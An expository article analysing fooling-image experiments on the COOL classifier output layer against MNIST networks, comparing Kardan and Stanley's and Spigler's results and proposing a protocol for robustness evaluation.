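Each classifier was tested in 200 trials, 20 per digit. Every trial used a new 28-by-28 seed of uniform random values between 0 and 1, and a generator with one fully connected layer, trained at a learning rate of 0.00001. A trial succeeded if the classifier's confidence in the target digit passed 99% within 10,000 updates.

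| | Conventional network | COOL network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real test digits | 99.14% | 99.18% |
| Successful trials | 100% | 47% |
| Average updates needed | under 13 | over 5,000 |
| Response to plain uniform noise | confidently an 8, more than 60% of the time | never confident |
| Successful trials for digit 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The 47% measures how often one kind of search finds fooling inputs for the COOL network, and corresponds to 94 successful trials. None of these had digit 1 as its target, so the success rate for the other nine digits was 52%. Kardan and Stanley show a fooling image for each of those nine, so the network has fooling inputs for at least nine of its ten classes.

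Kardan and Stanley don't state whether the average of over 5,000 updates includes failed trials. If each failure counts as 10,000 updates, the failures alone contribute 5,300 to the average, and the successes could have come quickly. If the average covers only successes, many of them came late, since successes spread evenly over the 10,000-update budget would average 5,000. In that case, allowing more updates would probably have raised the success rate.

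### What a 99% threshold requires

The same threshold is stricter for COOL than for a conventional network. Suppose the ten units of a class are exactly equal and their values add up to $S$. Each is then $S/10$, and the confidence is

$$P = 10^{10} \left(\frac{S}{10}\right)^{10} = S^{10}$$

For $P$ to reach 0.99, $S$ must reach 0.999, so the units of all the other classes together can have at most 0.1% of the softmax total, compared with 1% in a conventional network. The ten units must also be nearly equal. Five at 0.105 and five at 0.095 add up to the entire total but give a confidence of only 98.8%.

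Copying every output unit of a conventional network ten times and applying COOL's formula isolates the effect of the threshold. A class that had probability $p$ now gets $p^{10}$. The network labels every image as before, but an image that used to get 99% now gets 90.4%, and reaching 99% requires a $p$ of about 99.9%. With plain gradient descent on a score that responds evenly to each step, raising $p$ from 50% to 99.9% takes about ten times as many updates as raising it to 99%, because the gradient shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. COOL's formula can therefore slow a search tenfold without improving the classifier. But the slowdown in the experiment was more than 380-fold, so the threshold doesn't explain all of it.

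Real digits can reach the 99% confidence threshold. Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with newly trained networks and also measured their confidence on real test digits. The COOL network labelled 99.33% of them correctly, but only 93.54% correctly with more than 99% confidence. The conventional network's figures were 99.35% and 99%. At a threshold of 90%, COOL's second figure rose to 98.1%.

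Spigler argues that every fooling rate should be reported with a measure of how many real digits the network rejects. A network whose confidence always stayed just below the threshold would pass any fooling test, but it would also reject every real digit.

COOL's scale is partly a matter of choice. Kardan and Stanley raise $P$ to a power they call "softness", which they set to 1 in this experiment. A softness of 0.1 would turn $P$ into ten times the geometric mean of the units. The classes would rank in the same order, but a confidence of 90% would become about 99%. *The Competitive Overcomplete Output Layer* uses the geometric mean, which may explain why its result on noise looks so different. With ten units, a score of 0.995 on the geometric-mean scale corresponds to a product of only 0.951, so noise could score highly on that scale and still never pass 99% in the 2016 experiment.

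### What the failed trials leave open

The learning rate of 0.00001 may have been too low for 10,000 updates. With plain gradient descent, each update to a single-layer generator moves each raw output by about 0.0026 times its gradient. If the gradient stays at 0.01, the raw output moves by only 0.26 in 10,000 updates, too little to turn a grey pixel black or white. Adam could move it by up to 39 in as many updates. Kardan and Stanley don't name the optimiser, so 10,000 updates could have been barely enough or more than enough.

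The generator was also trained on the errors of the separate units instead of on the product, but with cross-entropy this should only make the steps smaller. *The Competitive Overcomplete Output Layer* derives the gradients, which confirm that the direction stays the same.

The result for digit 1 also comes from only 20 runs, all of which failed. If each run had a 10% chance of success, all 20 would still fail about 12% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, the failures rule out only success rates above about 14%. Every trial attacked the same trained COOL network, so the trials don't measure how much the result would vary if the network were retrained.

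### Spigler's comparison

Spigler used the same single-layer generator, learning rate, budget and number of trials, but varied several other parts of the test. The "accepted" column gives the share of real test digits that each network labelled correctly with confidence above the threshold.

| Network and hidden units | Threshold | Real digits accepted | Successful trials | Average updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
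| Conventional, ReLU | 90% | 99.23% | 100% | 64 |
| Conventional, ReLU | 99% | 99% | 99% | 187 |
| COOL, ReLU | 90% | 98.1% | 34.5% | 239 |
| COOL, ReLU | 99% | 93.54% | 4.5% | 313 |
| Conventional, sigmoid | 99% | 98.39% | 91% | 519 |
| COOL, sigmoid | 99% | 96.55% | 95.5% | 2,204 |

At the same threshold, the success rate against COOL networks with ten units per digit was 47% in the 2016 test and 4.5% with Spigler's ReLU network. Spigler attributes most of this difference to the ReLU units, and switching to sigmoid units did raise the rate to 95.5%. But that is about twice the 2016 rate, even though the 2016 network also used sigmoid units. Spigler's networks also had more convolutional filters and trained for a fixed 100 epochs, while Kardan and Stanley stopped training early. With sigmoid units, the search fooled COOL slightly more often than the conventional network but needed about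 four times as many updates.

A search can fail because of its step size, as some did on the COOL network with ReLU units. When Spigler raised the generator's learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.001, the success rate at the 90% threshold rose from 34.5% to 56.5%. The classifier was the same, so searches at the lower rate had missed fooling inputs that existed. The successful runs at that rate had taken only 239 updates on average out of 10,000, so most of the failed runs had probably got stuck and would have gained little from extra time.

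Spigler was testing a different defence, a denoising autoencoder attached to the classifier. The autoencoder learns to remove noise from its input, and it reconstructs images best when they resemble its training data. The defence lowers the classifier's confidence when the reconstruction error is large. No trial fooled it at either threshold, and it accepted 96.8% of real digits at the 99% threshold. However, the comparison favours the autoencoder, because Spigler set the strength of its correction separately for each threshold but kept COOL's softness fixed.

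In the trials with a 0% success rate, the generator's loss used the classifier's output before the autoencoder's correction, so the generator wasn't trained to raise the score that determined success. When Spigler trained the generator on the corrected score, 1% of trials succeeded, after 5,471 updates on average. The earlier trials had therefore missed fooling inputs because of their loss.

The same change had the opposite effect on COOL. When the loss used the product $P$, no trial fooled the network with ReLU units at 99%, compared with 4.5% of trials before. This is odd, because both losses should push the image in the same direction. Numerical error could be the cause. If each of the ten units starts at 0.00001, their product is $10^{-50}$, which a 32-bit program rounds to zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and a program that replaces the zero with a small constant passes back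 no gradient. Spigler doesn't describe the calculation in enough detail to check this.

On Fashion-MNIST, even the conventional network looked hard to fool at the 99% threshold, where the search succeeded in 30.5% of trials. At the 90% threshold, it succeeded in every trial. The search did not fool COOL at either threshold, but COOL accepted only 65.3% of real test images at 99%, compared with 89.27% for the conventional network.

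### The case for COOL

Kardan and Stanley argue that the number of updates rose sharply because the regions that the network labels with confidence shrank drastically, though they don't claim that COOL has no fooling inputs. They point out that the search had complete access to the network, while a real attacker might have only part of the training set or some of the classifier's outputs. They see the 47% success rate under these conditions as a sign that COOL could prevent fooling in many real situations, and the failures on digit 1 as a hint that each class may need its own number of units.

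Their comparison is informative because both networks faced the same search. Whatever the search's weaknesses, it succeeded almost at once on one network and failed more than half the time on the other. Spigler's results for ReLU networks support their conclusion, even after a rough correction for the threshold. With a threshold of 90% for COOL and 99% for the conventional network, the two accepted nearly the same share of real digits, but the success rate for fooling was 34.5% against COOL and 99% against the conventional network. The results for sigmoid networks don't support their conclusion.

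Some of Kardan and Stanley's evidence doesn't depend on searching for fooling inputs. In their test with merged two-digit networks, COOL raised accuracy on the test digits from 79.4% to 87.6%. With fully connected networks, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 82.2%, but only to 64.9% when Kardan and Stanley added the units' values instead of multiplying them. The gain therefore came from requiring the units to agree, as their theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, however, COOL lowered the merged network's test accuracy from 48.6% to 47.1%.

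The argument about access is weaker because searches that use only the classifier's output can fool ordinary image classifiers, and fooling images sometimes transfer from one network to another. Kardan and Stanley tested neither kind of attack on COOL. *The Competitive Overcomplete Output Layer* states that fooling images for COOL networks "certainly still exist", though they generally take more iterations to find.

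### Why a failed search doesn't prove robustness

Researchers testing defences against adversarial examples have often found that a search fails even though such examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven of them made gradient searches fail because the gradient was missing, random, or too small or large to use. Using attacks that worked around the faulty gradients, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. They write that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can.

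A classifier that withstands an attack adapted to its defence may still be vulnerable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to adapt their attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks always need careful tuning and can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) has since introduced a benchmark for measuring automation, in which language models write attacks on image-classifier defences.

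Standard sets of attacks still catch many errors in robustness estimates. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and found that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness of most of them by more than ten percentage points.

However, a stronger attack can't correct a faulty score. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes tests of language-model defences in which only the text in one internal slot changed, while the attack, prompts, defence and judge stayed the same. Depending on that text, the defence had a statistically significant benefit in three of four cases or in none. COOL's threshold raises a similar problem, because the success rate depends on whether the network is scored by the product or by its tenth root, even when the network and the search stay the same.

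*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a check that applies to the 2016 experiment. An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, because it can at least turn the image into a real member of the target class. A fooling search has this freedom within the valid pixel range, and a single-layer generator can produce any image. About 11% of MNIST test digits are 1s, so Spigler's COOL network could not have accepted 93.54% of all test digits without accepting many 1s. If the 2016 network also accepted real 1s at 99%, the 20 failed searches for that digit missed images that it would have accepted.

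Those missed images might all have been recognisable 1s, so the failures still don't show that the network had a fooling input for that digit. The best result for a classifier in a fooling test is that the search always reaches the threshold but finds only images that look like real members of the target class. Spigler came close to this with a strongly regularised version of the autoencoder. Every trial reached the threshold, after about 6,500 updates on average, but the images closely resembled real digits. This is better evidence of robustness than a success rate of zero, although this version accepted only 87.84% of real digits.

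### A test protocol

To compare classifiers fairly, the tester can choose a confidence threshold for each one, rather than using 99% for all of them, so that every classifier labels the same share of held-out real images correctly and with confidence above its threshold. That share might be 95%, but if any classifier can't reach it, the tester needs to lower the target for all of them. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting ordinary accuracy against the rejection threshold, and this plot also shows how much accuracy is lost in achieving a low fooling rate.

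The search should then maximise the same score that decides success. For COOL, the program should calculate the logarithm of the confidence directly from the logarithms of the units, so that the product never rounds to zero:

$$\ln P = \omega \ln \omega + \ln y_1 + \dots + \ln y_\omega$$

The search also needs a control, a classifier that it ought to fool. A conventional network can serve as one, but a better control for COOL is that network with each output unit copied ten times, because it uses COOL's formula but has all the conventional network's weaknesses. If the search fails on this control as well, the fault lies in the threshold, the loss or the search settings.

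The main test repeats the search with different seeds, step sizes and methods:

```
c = threshold at which f labels 95% of held-out real images
    correctly and with score above c

for each target class t:
    for each search method, step size and seed:
        run the search for N updates on the loss -log(score[t])
        record the first update at which the rounded image has score[t] > c
        save that image

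plot the share of successful runs against the number of updates
if the curve is still rising at N, double N and run again
```

Because the program records when each run succeeds, one set of runs gives the success rate for every budget up to $N$. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the success rate levels off as the budget grows and that doubling the number of updates doesn't raise it. They cite work that found it effective to use at least ten random starting points, and one attack that needed a million iterations. Step sizes should differ by factors of ten, since a 100-fold change altered Spigler's result. If most successes come early and the other runs stall, new seeds and step sizes are likely to help more than a larger budget.

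The search methods have to work differently from one another. A single-layer generator and a bounded gradient search over the pixels are the same search, so running both adds nothing. A convolutional generator or a greedy search without gradients would be a real alternative, as would starting from images that already fool a similar conventional network. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, warns that defences typically counter specific attacks and don't resist other kinds.

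Gradient-free searches also help diagnose failures. They use less information than gradient searches, so they should do worse. If they succeed where gradient searches fail, Carlini and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the gradient is misleading or missing. Scoring many random images is another useful check, because a gradient search that misses what random sampling finds is faulty.

People then need to look at the saved images. The tester can mix them with real images and plain noise, and ask people who don't know the target classes to name what each image shows or answer "none of these". An image counts as a fooling input only if most people don't see the target class in it. The real images show whether the participants are paying attention, and the noise shows how often they report a digit that isn't there.

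The results can then separate causes that a single success rate would combine:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The success rate is still rising at the end of the budget | The search was too short |
| Another step size finds more | The first setting was unsuitable |
| A gradient-free search beats the gradient search | The gradient is faulty or too small |
| The search also fails on the control network | The loss, threshold or settings are at fault |
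| Few real images pass the threshold | The classifier avoids fooling partly by rejecting real data |
| All searches fail, although real images pass | The searches missed images that exist, so the result is inconclusive |
| Searches succeed, but people recognise the target class | The classifier resisted these searches |

Carlini and colleagues advise scoring each example by the most successful attack on it, rather than averaging over attacks. In a fooling test, this means reporting whether any run found an unrecognisable image that fooled the classifier for each class. By that measure, the 2016 search fooled COOL on nine of the ten digits. For the remaining digit, the report should give the number of runs, the methods, the step sizes and the budget, so that another tester can try something different.
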